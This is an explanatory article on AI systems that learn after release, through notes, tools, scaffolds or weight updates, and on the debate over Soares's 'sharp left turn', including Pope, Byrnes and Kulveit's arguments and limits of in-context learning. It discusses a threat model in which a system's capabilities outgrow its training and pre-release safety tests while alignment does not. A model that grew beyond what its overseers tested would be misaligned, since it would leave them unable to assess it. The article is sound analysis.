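# Self-directed learning after release as a route for AI capability to outgrow training

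## What does it mean for an AI system to learn after release?

Most AI models stop learning before release. Their developers train and test them, and their internal settings then stay fixed however many people use them. But some coding assistants now keep notes between jobs, and at least one company retrains its released model every few hours on what its users do. A system that retains what it learns in use might eventually gain skills that its training didn't give it. Tests done before release would then have covered a weaker system than the one now running. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, called an extreme version of this worry the "sharp left turn", in which capabilities extend far beyond training while alignment does not.

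### Training, release and the fixed model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mesh of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, which is set during training. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The range of situations and material used throughout training is the model's training distribution.

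The developer next builds the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system can change while the model inside it stays the same. "Release" here means when people, either the public or the developer's own staff, start using the system for real work.

After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, partly for safety and partly because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, adds that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could quickly teach the model to be racist.

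A model's behavior in a conversation depends on its weights and its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, any files the model has opened and its own earlier replies. A model shown three dates in a company's odd format will usually write the fourth correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it can look a lot like ordinary learning until the conversation ends. The next conversation starts with the same weights but an empty window, so the model no longer has the date format.

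An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffold, sometimes called a "harness", is the software that supplies the tools, prompts and working loop. An agent can work for hours on one job and still start the next with no memory of it.

### Where a lasting change can live

Deployment-time learning means any change made after release that a system carries from one task to later ones. Thinking longer about a problem does not count, because it may help a model solve the problem but leaves the system unchanged afterwards. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between test-time scaling, which uses extra computation on the current task, and test-time learning, which leaves a persistent or semi-persistent change in the system's state.

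The simplest place to keep such a change is the context window. If a user keeps one conversation open all week, Monday's corrections are still in the window on Friday. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens (words or parts of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. Eventually the window fills, and the software has to compress or drop some of the text.

A memory file can carry knowledge from one session to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window but can keep a folder of notes for each project. The agent decides what to record, such as the user's preferences, corrections, deadlines and where to find the issue tracker. The start of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads automatically at the next session, and the agent opens more detailed notes when it needs them. Users can also write a file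 of standing instructions that carries over between sessions, but only the agent's own notes are self-directed, meaning that the system itself chooses what to try, record or keep.

An agent can also store what it learns in tools. After struggling to reset a test database, it might save a script that does the job, so that the next reset takes one command instead of twenty minutes of trial and error. A change to the scaffold goes further because it alters the routine in which the model works. In Claude Code, for example, a "hook" can run the tests before every commit whatever the model decides to do, whereas the model may not follow a note asking it to run them.

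Finally, a system can learn after release through updates to its weights. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, turns its users' interactions with its Composer model into a training signal and produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. This is deployment-time learning, but it isn't self-directed, because the company runs the pipeline and the model chooses none of it. It is also a borderline case of deployment-time learning. Niu and colleagues would exclude improvements that arrive only through a separate offline pipeline, and that distinction is hard to apply to a five-hour cycle. Methods that update weights on the tasks the system encounters after release are called test-time training.

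Not everyone accepts notes as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a chatbot with memory to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself instead. The comparison is fair to the model but less helpful for judging what the whole system can do, since good enough notes might let it do a lot without any change to the weights. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for both kinds of change. It writes the agent's state as a pair, $(\theta, M)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $M$ is everything persistent in the scaffold, such as memories and skills. Learning is then any procedure that uses past tasks to change $\theta$, $M$ or both.

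### What makes a continual learner effective

By that standard, almost any agent with a notes folder is a continual learner, so the label alone is not very informative. A more useful definition treats continual learning as a matter of degree. An effective continual learner undergoes persistent updates throughout its working life, gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

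A context window that lasts through a three-month project is "persistent" enough for that project, even if it isn't permanent. The "efficiently" requirement is harder to meet, because experience after release provides little feedback. Tan and colleagues contrast it with a training gym, where an agent can attempt the same task repeatedly and receive a score each time. At work, a user assigns a task, comments once on the result and moves on, so the agent never learns how a different attempt would have turned out.

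Forgetting is also a matter of degree, since people lose skills they don't practice and nobody concludes that they cannot learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trains a learner in stages and, after each stage, tests it on all of them. It measures forgetting by subtracting the learner's score just after learning an early stage from its final score on that stage. It also compares the learner's score on a stage it has not yet reached with the base model's score there, which shows whether earlier experience prepared it for something new.

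The same experiments complicate the definition in two ways. First, the loss can occur even when the weights don't change. One method that only rewrote the prompt gained almost 40% on financial questions, then dropped nearly back to its starting level after it moved on to biology. Second, retaining everything is also a fault, because facts change and a learner has to overwrite the outdated ones while leaving the rest alone. The paper calls the failure to do so "catastrophic memorizing". For example, an agent whose notes describe last year's database can perform worse than one with no notes.

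### Three meanings of "beyond training"

A freight company might use an agent as a programmer. The company's code is private, so nothing about it appeared in the agent's training. In a weak sense, everything the agent learns there is beyond its training, but the things it learns differ a good deal from one another.

In its first week, the agent finds that one table stores shipment weights in kilograms and another in pounds. The agent could not have guessed this fact, which will save time on many later tasks, but knowing it does not make the agent a better programmer.

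By the second month, the system can change the structure of a live database table without stopping the service. It already knew from training how to add a column, copy old records across and switch traffic over gradually, but not how to order these steps so that the change would work with this company's nightly billing run. After three failures and a success, it has combined the concepts it knew into a new skill, a procedure that also works on tables it has never touched.

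It is harder to say what counts as a new concept. Suppose the company occasionally bills a customer twice, and its engineers have treated each incident as a separate bug. The agent reads through forty incidents and finds that they share a condition nobody has named, in which one service has the shipment marked as closed while another has it marked as paused. It can then use this category to predict which other parts of the code will fail. A sceptic could reasonably object that this is a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events), which every programming textbook covers, and that the agent has only filled in local details. Almost any new concept can be described in existing terms once somebody has it, so the boundary between the second meaning and the third is unclear, and much of the disagreement about how far a system could go is about where to draw it.

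Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes several achievements that the phrase "learned the concept" can refer to. A system may recombine familiar elements, build a new representation from a description, or infer a new criterion from examples. Keeping the result for later use is a further achievement. If a senior engineer explains the closed-but-paused condition in a note, the agent learns it from a description. Inferring it from the incident reports is a different achievement, and only that is evidence that the agent could get further without a teacher.

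Wu's main example shows why a system's success in using knowledge cannot settle whether it can learn. Two systems hold the same map of six places and run the same route-finding procedure, so they give the same answer to every question about the map. Each then receives reports on a different environment, covering all fifteen possible connections between its six places. One system draws a new map while the other keeps the old one, a difference that no test on the original map could have revealed. Similarly, an agent that works expertly from somebody else's guide to a codebase has not shown that it could have written the guide.

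Inferring a rule from examples is easier when the possible rules are given in advance. In another of Wu's cases, a system is given six possible rules and must work out which one defines a category of devices. Wu counts this as genuine but modest acquisition. The freight agent would need some ability to come up with candidate rules itself if no one had suggested looking at disagreements between services.

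### Measuring what experience added

Suppose the freight agent fixes bugs faster in its third month than in its first. It may have learned something, or the later bugs may have been easier. The way to find out is to run the same model on the same tasks with nothing carried over between them, a stateless baseline. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on task $t$ as

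$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. Whatever makes a task easy or hard enters both terms and cancels.

One of their six test domains is close to the running example. An agent tries to fix 19 real bugs, nine in one Python library and then ten in another, taking up to 40 steps on each. A fix on the first step earns a reward of 1, later fixes earn less, and failure earns 0. An agent that needs 21 steps without its history and 11 with it scores 0.5 and 0.75, a gain of 0.25. A stronger model that needs five steps with or without its history scores 0.9 both times, so it gains nothing because it hasn't learned from its earlier work.

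The published results include a milder case of the same thing. Averaged over the six domains, GPT-5.4 with a notepad had a normalised reward of 8.0%, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad. But GPT-5.4's gain was only 7.8%, compared with 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference in reward is within the margin of error and the difference in gain is well outside it, so a ranking by raw score would have missed the test's only evidence about learning. On the bug-fixing task, the top-ranked system performed about the same with or without its history. Both libraries are public, and models may have seen them in training, which would leave less to discover than in a private codebase. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a system becomes more skilled by spending time in a codebase.

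A positive gain shows that experience helped, but the experience may have drawn out an ability the system already had rather than created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) makes this distinction for the training that follows pre-training, and it also applies to learning after release. The paper starts from a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts and search. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more reliable, while creation adds new ones to it. The budget matters because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text, including a correct proof of nearly anything, so almost no behaviour would count as new if it only had to be possible.

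Elicitation can look dramatic. When training rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its original self, the odds between two responses $a$ and $b$ shift according to

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before training, $q$ the probability after it, $R$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the pull back towards the original model. Take a model that can already carry out a good approach but chooses a bad one a thousand times as often. The first term on the right is then about −6.9. If the reward term is 10, the good approach ends up about 22 times as likely as the bad one. If those are the only two options, the good approach goes from roughly 0.1% of attempts to 96%.

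A rough way to check whether learning added a new ability is to give the original model many more attempts. If the freight agent finds the right fix once in 200 attempts without its notes and every time with them, the notes mostly drew out an ability it already had. The result depends on the number of attempts, as Li and Liu accept, because a fix that never appears in ten attempts may appear in ten thousand. The check also doesn't separate the three meanings of "beyond training". A note about kilograms and pounds can make a correct answer reachable for the first time, which is an expansion by Li and Liu's criterion, though nobody would call it a new ability. Testing the agent on an unfamiliar codebase helps distinguish such facts from broader learning, because the facts stop applying and any remaining advantage must come from something more general.

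For an employer or a safety tester, a system that goes from succeeding once in a thousand attempts to succeeding almost every time has changed, wherever the ability came from. But elicitation can only bring out behaviours the model could already produce, and the gains end once those behaviours are reliable. To grow well past its training, a system would also need to acquire new skills and concepts, each making it possible to learn more.

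## Why might learning after release carry a system far beyond its training?

Humans are the best example of a learner that went far beyond the process that shaped it. Natural selection fitted the human brain to a life of hunting and foraging, and people with much the same brain later flew to the Moon. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that a team will at some point build an AI system that can master "fields like physics, bioengineering, and psychology", probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans learned to build rockets without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

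Soares argues that good thinking acts as an attractor, because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. A system trained hard enough on varied tasks would therefore tend towards general competence that also works in fields outside its training. This differs from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself. Humans can't redesign their own brains, yet they can fly faster, higher and with more cargo than any other animal.

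The essay doesn't say when the learning would happen. A system might absorb so much in training that it enters a new field already competent, or it might enter the field ignorant and work things out after release. Soares also says that he is stating his point rather than arguing for it, so the case for learning after release has to draw on other writers too. It has five premises:

1. A general method of finding things out works even in fields where the learner has had no training.
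2. An AI system can use such a method after release and keep the results.
3. The system can tell its good ideas from its bad ones well enough for the results to be worth keeping.
4. The results build on one another, so the gains don't soon run out.
5. These gains are large next to what developers add by training new models.

If the first four hold, a system could eventually go far beyond its training. The fifth determines how much that would matter, because an agent that improves slowly for a year may still be worse than next year's model at release.

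### A method that works in unfamiliar fields

The premise that a general method can work in an unfamiliar field is the least controversial, because science depends on it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, observes that the same scientific method served physicists in the seventeenth century and biotechnologists in the twenty-first. The method should work in any orderly universe, because a wrong idea eventually leads to a failed prediction or plan.

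A system that has a method for finding things out still has to learn about each field, though. The main critic of Soares's prediction is Quintin Pope (2023), whose essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Pope expects an AI to have difficulty becoming competent in a new domain without gathering new data from it, just as scientific theories make only limited progress without new experiments. The freight company's agent can use one debugging method on any code: reproduce the fault, change one thing, and run the tests again. But it has to read a customer's contract to learn the terms for late deliveries.

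It is less clear that language models have a method as general as the human one. Early in 2026 Byrnes told the podcaster Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that these models struggle more the further they get from anything in their training material. He conceded that, if pressed for a guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what they can now do, and that "plateau", his earlier word for their future, had never been the right one. Chess engines haven't reached a plateau either, he said, since they keep getting better at chess. Liron replied that the models' difficulty with novelty offers little protection when they can already program almost anything. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the limit Byrnes described, although a proof can come from combining known concepts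 in a new way.

### How learning can move outside training

A released system could learn in ways other than through the developer's training algorithm. These might be faster, much as people pick up ideas from each other far faster than their genes change.

Besides keeping notes, an agent could search over prompts, trying many wordings of its own instructions and keeping whichever works best. If the freight agent fixes more bugs when instructed to reproduce each one first, it can save that instruction and start every later job with it.

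Training might also unintentionally produce a general learning algorithm. A model might start with separate rules of thumb for separate domains, and further training might replace them with one procedure for making sense of whatever is in the context window. The system would lose what it had worked out this way when the window emptied, unless it also had a memory that lasted. If that memory kept growing, the system could build on its earlier results and might eventually learn enough to do things it previously couldn't.

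Removing a system's memory might not stop this, because its output can come back to it as input. Suppose the freight company deletes its agent's notes folder. The agent's code, comments and bug reports are still in the company's repository, and the agent will read them on its next job, so the repository acts as a memory even though nobody designed it to be one.

Agents already keep notes and save instructions, so systems can already learn after release and retain the results. The dispute is about what kind of learning this is. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and argues that memories and documentation supply information, while real gains in intelligence come with the next model. Byrnes takes a similar view in the discussion of *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), arguing that a language model's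 understanding has to be in its weights, whatever its notes contain.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain what open-ended learning requires. A group of mathematicians is locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They receive no new textbooks or data, yet they come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics. The knowledge is permanent, and they would discover more if they stayed longer.

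AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, also improves the longer it trains. But it has the rules of chess built in, and they determine the result of every game. Mathematicians developed their whole subject without an automatic check of this kind, relying on their sense of whether an idea was plausible and fit with the rest of mathematics.

Byrnes identifies three ingredients in this kind of progress. The mathematicians generate and share ideas, select those that seem true or useful, and accumulate them, so that a lemma from the first week can support a theorem in the third. Natural selection has the same ingredients, since it produces variations, keeps those that work and then varies the survivors. Without selection, nonsense accumulates, as in Byrnes's example of misleading AI-generated pictures flooding image searches. If the mathematicians kept no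 record of their results, they would have to rediscover them each week.

A rough calculation shows how much an agent's ability to build on its own ideas depends on filtering out the wrong ones. Suppose that one in ten of its new ideas is right and that it records 90% of the right ones in its notes. If it also records 10% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 ideas it keeps nine right and nine wrong, so half its notes are false. A new result that relies on five of these notes has about a 3% chance that all five are true. If the agent's ideas are no better but only 1% of the wrong ones get through, about 91% of the notes are true and the chance rises to 62%. It also helps if the agent can go back and remove a false note, because every later result that relies on the note inherits the error.

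The mathematicians in the thought experiment had years of training in mathematics before they were locked in, so it shows learning that continues within a familiar field. Soares's claim also needs learning that opens up new fields. A month is also too short to show that the gains never run out. The history of mathematics is better evidence for that, but the mathematicians in that history weren't locked in. They took problems from physics and commerce, and they trained students who saw what their teachers had missed.

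In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not have the full combination to any significant degree, because their selection of ideas didn't accumulate. He accepted that models could judge ideas, since a chatbot will often give a decent answer when asked whether an idea is plausible, and reasoning models regularly catch their own mistakes. But a person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a healthy scientific community removes the error from its next textbook, whereas a model's corrections lasted only as long as the context window. Byrnes considers the context window far more limited than a change to the weights. Training does change the weights permanently, but in his view it is partly anchored to what humans already know.

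That description is now somewhat out of date, because an agent with a notes folder can record that an approach failed. This is cumulative selection, at least in form. It is much less certain that the agent selects well, given the mixed gains Asawa and colleagues measured. Released systems have the ingredients for open-ended growth, but in a weak form, and the case for such growth depends on those ingredients getting much stronger.

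### The precedent of human culture

Human history is the main reason to think that accumulated learning could add more capability than the process that produced the learner. People 100,000 years ago had basically the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools and their descendants make nuclear weapons. Genes changed little in that time, while knowledge grew enormously as each generation added to what it inherited. If genetic evolution corresponds to training, and culture to learning after release, then learning after release might eventually contribute far more than training did.

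Early humans improved by learning things and keeping what they learned, and Byrnes uses the comparison to distinguish this route from two more familiar ones. In the first, people improve the AI. Language models have mostly improved this way, through more layers, better data and better training methods, but no outside intelligence did anything like that for early humans. In the second, AI systems design better AI systems. The human counterpart would be breeding cleverer descendants, which early humans did not do.

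Pope accepts that human capability jumped but thinks the jump had a cause that AI development lacks. In most animals, he argues, each generation learns a great deal and then dies, and the learning dies with it. All that passes to the next generation is a slight shift in the genes. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Suppose that culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what a generation learns. The result is still

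$$1.2 \times 10^{9} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 10^{5},$$

so culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Humans shot ahead, on this account, because they found a way around an enormous waste.

AI developers have no such waste to get around, because they put much of their computation into one large training run and what the model learns stays in its weights. They would face it if they trained millions of tiny models, deleted each one and kept only a faint trace of what it learned. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together use only about a ninth as much as the newest. Reusing that work perfectly would therefore bring a modest gain, far less than a factor of 100,000.

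The biology behind this objection is disputed. Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, points out that animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. They teach and imitate, and young beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the animal makes a hand movement and when it sees another animal make one, which seems useful for copying. If evolution had so many ways to preserve what animals learned, it would be strange if such a large potential gain from doing so had gone unused. Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have been a new kind of search that ran across many brains at once, outlived all of them and led to discoveries such as fire and trade.

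Pope answers that the channels through which animals pass advantages to their offspring were already full. A dam gives each generation of beavers much the same head start, while the human inheritance keeps growing. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the explanation of what sets humans apart. The difference is now that their stock of knowledge grows without an obvious ceiling, which is close to what Byrnes calls accumulation.

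### How much one precedent can prove

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that human history must count for something. If civilisation had instead taken millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains, people would surely treat that as a reason to expect slow and steady gains from AI. Pope replied to Mowshowitz with a point about probabilities. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that general features of learning systems cause jumps in capability, and let $J$ be the human jump. Observing $J$ multiplies the odds on $G$ by

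$$\frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \text{not } G)}.$$

On Pope's reading, Soares needs the bottom term to be close to zero, so that only a general tendency could explain the human case. Pope puts both terms close to one, arguing that evolution's wastefulness would have produced the jump anyway. Someone who starts out 20% confident in $G$ would then stay at 20%. If the bottom term were 0.01, their confidence would rise to 96%, and if it were 0.5, to 33%. These figures are illustrative. Kulveit's doubts make either extreme hard to defend, because nobody understands the human jump well enough to be nearly certain whether it would have happened without a general tendency. Human history is therefore weak evidence that AI will see a similar jump.

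The human case is much better evidence that a learner with a fixed design can come to do far more than it could at first. To show this without involving evolution, Byrnes imagines a designer who builds humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, leaves, and comes back today. Their brains are unchanged, but humans have invented science and transformed the world, and much of what they do would surprise her. Pope's arithmetic doesn't apply to this version, which has no wasteful outer process for culture to overtake.

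Byrnes also replies to Pope, whom he reads as arguing that humans pass on ideas at a much higher rate than other animals, that language models already resemble humans in this respect, and that no jump therefore remains. Byrnes objects that this covers only how ideas are generated and transmitted, and that somebody still has to reject the bad ones and build on the good ones. In January 2025 he thought that people were doing this for AI systems, and he expected a much bigger change once the systems could do it themselves. He also denies that the human jump was a one-time event, since people are still generating, selecting and accumulating ideas. He is confident that another 100,000 years would surprise the imaginary designer even more than the last 100,000.

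The reply identifies a real gap in Pope's comparison between humans and AI, but Pope does consider selection. In his exchange with Mowshowitz, he describes a loop that has all three ingredients. A model produces many outputs, a classifier picks out the better ones, and the next model trains on those. The classifier could be a person, a test or another model. Pope accepts that repeated rounds can keep raising the model's ability as long as the classifier's scores track real quality. In most domains, he expects the scores to eventually stop tracking quality and the gains to stop. He and Byrnes largely agree about how the loop works but disagree about how long it would keep working in fields without a clear test of success, such as checkmate in chess.

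Pope's argument about waste also applies better to training than to use. Kulveit points out that GPT-4 loses in a new chat whatever a user explained in the last one. When a model works something out in a session and then loses it, the result is rather like Pope's animal that learns and dies. At 20,000 queries a second, a rate that Byrnes quotes for the chatbot company Character.AI, one service would handle about 1.7 billion a day. Most of them presumably teach nothing new, and a short conversation is much less than a lifetime, so the lost learning may be worth far less than what was lost in evolution. Still, Pope's calculation about reusing old training runs can't show that it is worth little. Pope treats AI systems that seek out new training data as a possible source of fast progress, and as a closer match to human culture than AI systems that do AI research.

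Pope's objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that a jump like the human one is waiting to happen than against the idea that a system could get very far if it selected well and kept building. Byrnes gives a convincing account of what such a system would need, but the success of human mathematicians doesn't show that an AI system can meet those requirements. The human example makes Soares's prediction a credible possibility but doesn't establish how likely it is.

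The weakest premise is that learning after release would add much compared with training new models. Developers replace their models often, and a replacement trained with far more computation could easily outdo a year of one agent's experience. But the old agent's notes are text, so the new model can read them and use what the freight agent learned about the billing run, provided that a model can learn something really new by reading.

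## Can a model with fixed weights learn a new concept from text?

A language model can pick up facts by reading, such as which of the freight company's tables stores weights in pounds. But Byrnes argues that a model whose weights stay fixed cannot acquire a deep new concept from any amount of text, whoever wrote it. If he is right, notes can help an agent with work it already understands, but they can't give it the concepts it would need in a field that its training left out.

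### How a prompt changes a model's answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and it produces each token in a forward pass, a single trip through its stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token in the window, called activations, which represent what it has computed about that token so far. A mechanism called attention lets each token use the activations of earlier tokens, so the activations for the word "it" can include information about the noun the word refers to. The weights control all these computations and are the same for every prompt, so whatever the model learns from a prompt has to be in the activations.

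The simplest kind of in-context learning is copying, in which the model finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and repeats what followed it. Copying is hard to distinguish from applying a rule because the two usually give the same answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a task where the two give different answers. In one prompt, "small" adds the ending -il to a made-up word, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions writes wug-or-nak, while a model that copies the closest example writes wug-or-um. The endings change with every prompt, so memorising them doesn't help.

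Of the 17 models tested, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the split. A Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied, while a Qwen model with 1.7 billion applied the definitions. The researchers also tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. The model could recall each ending separately hundreds of billions of tokens before it could reliably choose the right combination. Its accuracy passed chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it wrote the correct form without a list of options only after about 3.6 trillion.

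When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on another billion tokens, passages that define a term and later use it improved the model's ability to learn from definitions no more than ordinary text did. Documents that defined some endings and then included a question about a combination of them did improve it. Models seem to acquire this skill through practice, so a model may be bad at it for lack of practice rather than because of any basic limit.

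### Hypotheses that training supplied

One theory treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) set out an early version. On this view, training leaves a model with a stock of hypotheses about what kind of text it might be reading, and the prompt shifts the balance between them:

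$$p(y \mid x, C) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid C), \qquad p(h \mid C) \propto p(C \mid h)\,p(h).$$

Here $C$ is the context, $x$ the new question, $y$ a possible answer and $h$ a hypothesis, such as "this text translates English into French". The prior, $p(h)$, reflects how common texts fitting $h$ were in training. The model weights each hypothesis by its prior and by how well it fits the context, then averages the predictions. No part of the model has to do this calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference "amortized" because training does the computationally heavy work of finding a rule once, and each forward pass reuses it.

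A hypothesis that starts out very unlikely can still become the most probable one. If its prior odds are one to a million and it assigns each example ten times the probability that the alternatives do, six examples bring its odds to even. But a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero after any number of examples.

The theory fits small models well. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned artificial prediction tasks and closely matched the mixture of hypotheses that Bayes' rule prescribes. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) uses the same theory to explain why its models answered unfamiliar tasks as if they were the nearest familiar ones, which would be expected if all their possible hypotheses came from training. But the paper acknowledges that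 Bayesian theories are still too loose to predict how large transformers will do on really new tasks.

It is hard to say which hypotheses have a prior of zero. Eight of the models in the made-up-word test preferred the right combination of endings they had never seen, so a hypothesis can evidently be a general template, such as "this text defines some word parts and then joins them". A large model may have many such templates and may be able to put one inside another. The theory implies a limit, but it doesn't show whether a new branch of mathematics would be beyond it.

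### Why imitating a learner may not teach a model to learn

Language models get most of their knowledge by imitation, since pre-training rewards them for predicting what people wrote. In an essay on imitation and continual learning, Byrnes argues that even a very good imitator of people wouldn't pick up their ability to learn.

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a transformer watching another program learn the Atari game Breakout. The other program is a deep Q network, which learns by trial and error, changing its own weights as it plays. Over a million steps it improves from random play to expertise, and the transformer learns to predict its moves. Then somebody freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on. The original program might discover new strategies over the next ten million moves. Byrnes doesn't think the frozen transformer would do the same, because it would have to reproduce,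 with its activations alone, the effect of millions of weight changes in a different network.

This is the Bayesian limit applied to learning itself. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would eventually find the one that describes the deep Q network's learning, but a transformer can consider only what its own forward passes can compute. Byrnes says that allowing it 10,000 passes, with written reasoning between them, wouldn't change the argument. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of introductory category theory, but not the learning that took him from one to the other, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field its training data doesn't contain.

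Some readers of the essay pointed to experiments in which a transformer, trained on the record of another agent's learning, seemed to have learned how to learn. In one experiment, the transformer improved much faster than the agent it was trained on. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take an hour to find a video-game boss's weak point and then beating the boss in five minutes. The viewer has learned how to beat that boss, which is different from learning how to learn. The reader who had cited the graph from that experiment agreed that he had misread it, but still thought that other results from the same line of work showed real learning on new tasks.

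Another reader trained a small network to imitate a good strategy for choosing between slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 steps and was still learning successfully at step 100. This is a counterexample to the claim that imitation can never produce a learner. But the network was an LSTM, an older design with a running memory, and keeping a tally of payouts is much easier than building one idea on another for years.

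A reader pointed out that the essay's title is about imitation, while current models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. Byrnes admitted that he had been moving between several beliefs. His case against current models depends mostly on a second thought experiment.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes imagines developers training a language model from scratch on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly, to see whether it can build on the ideas. He strongly predicts that it can't.

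A textbook might define an eigenvector as a vector that a matrix stretches without turning. This is little help to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is or how it acts on a vector, and the sentences that explain those ideas use other unfamiliar terms. A model that lacks these concepts has to interpret the text well enough in one forward pass to write a useful first token. Each later pass has one more token in the window but uses the same weights, so the book is as unintelligible on the thousandth pass as it was on the first.

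A human student would also be lost on the first day, but after some weeks of study she could read the same sentence easily because her brain had changed. Byrnes adds that if she sent her notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject. The notes are useful to her because she has already learned what they mean.

The example relies on a fact about transformers that his critics accept. A forward pass goes through $L$ layers in order, so it can perform at most about $L$ steps that each depend on the one before. A longer prompt, even a thousand pages of textbook, gives the model more to process in parallel but no more steps in sequence, because information in a forward pass never moves to an earlier layer. For example, something the model works out about token 12 at layer 7 can't affect token 72 at layer 4. If understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding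 matrix multiplication, and that requires first understanding matrices, the whole chain has to fit into the available layers.

Writing gets around this limit, at a price. Each time the model writes a token, the result of its last layer goes back in at the first, so $T$ tokens allow a chain of up to $T \times L$ steps. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens could take 40,000 steps in sequence. But only the token itself makes the trip from top to bottom. If the model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each handover carries at most

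$$\log_2 V$$

bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The activations behind that token typically contain thousands of numbers. Later tokens can still consult those activations, but only from layers above the ones that produced them.

### Can a model explain a concept to itself?

A single token carries only seventeen bits, but an explanation of 200 tokens could carry over 3,000, which is plenty for a definition and an example. In the main reply to Byrnes, a commenter built on this point, suggesting that the model could work out what a matrix is and write itself a clear description. When the model next processed that description, its early layers might form a compact representation of the idea. The model could then use the activations stored at the full stop whenever the concept was needed later in the text, much as it would use updated weights.

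Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain clear descriptions already. He argued that anything the model writes just adds more text like the textbooks, which the model would read with the same weights and the same number of layers. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra.

Checking whether $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ illustrates the dispute. Multiplying the matrix by the vector gives $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$ and $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$. The result, $(3,3)$, is three times the original vector, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector. A model that knew only arithmetic could work this out by looking up the rule and writing down each step, without ever having to handle the whole subject in one forward pass.

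Byrnes accepts that this kind of success is possible, since a language model can in principle simulate any computer step by step without understanding what the computer is doing. But he doubts that it could make progress of its own. Someone who understands eigenvectors can see that they are what to calculate when asked how a population of young and old animals changes from year to year. A model that had to work through every definition in writing might never think to try them. A concept has to be quick to use to help in this way, and the disagreement is about whether text alone can make it so.

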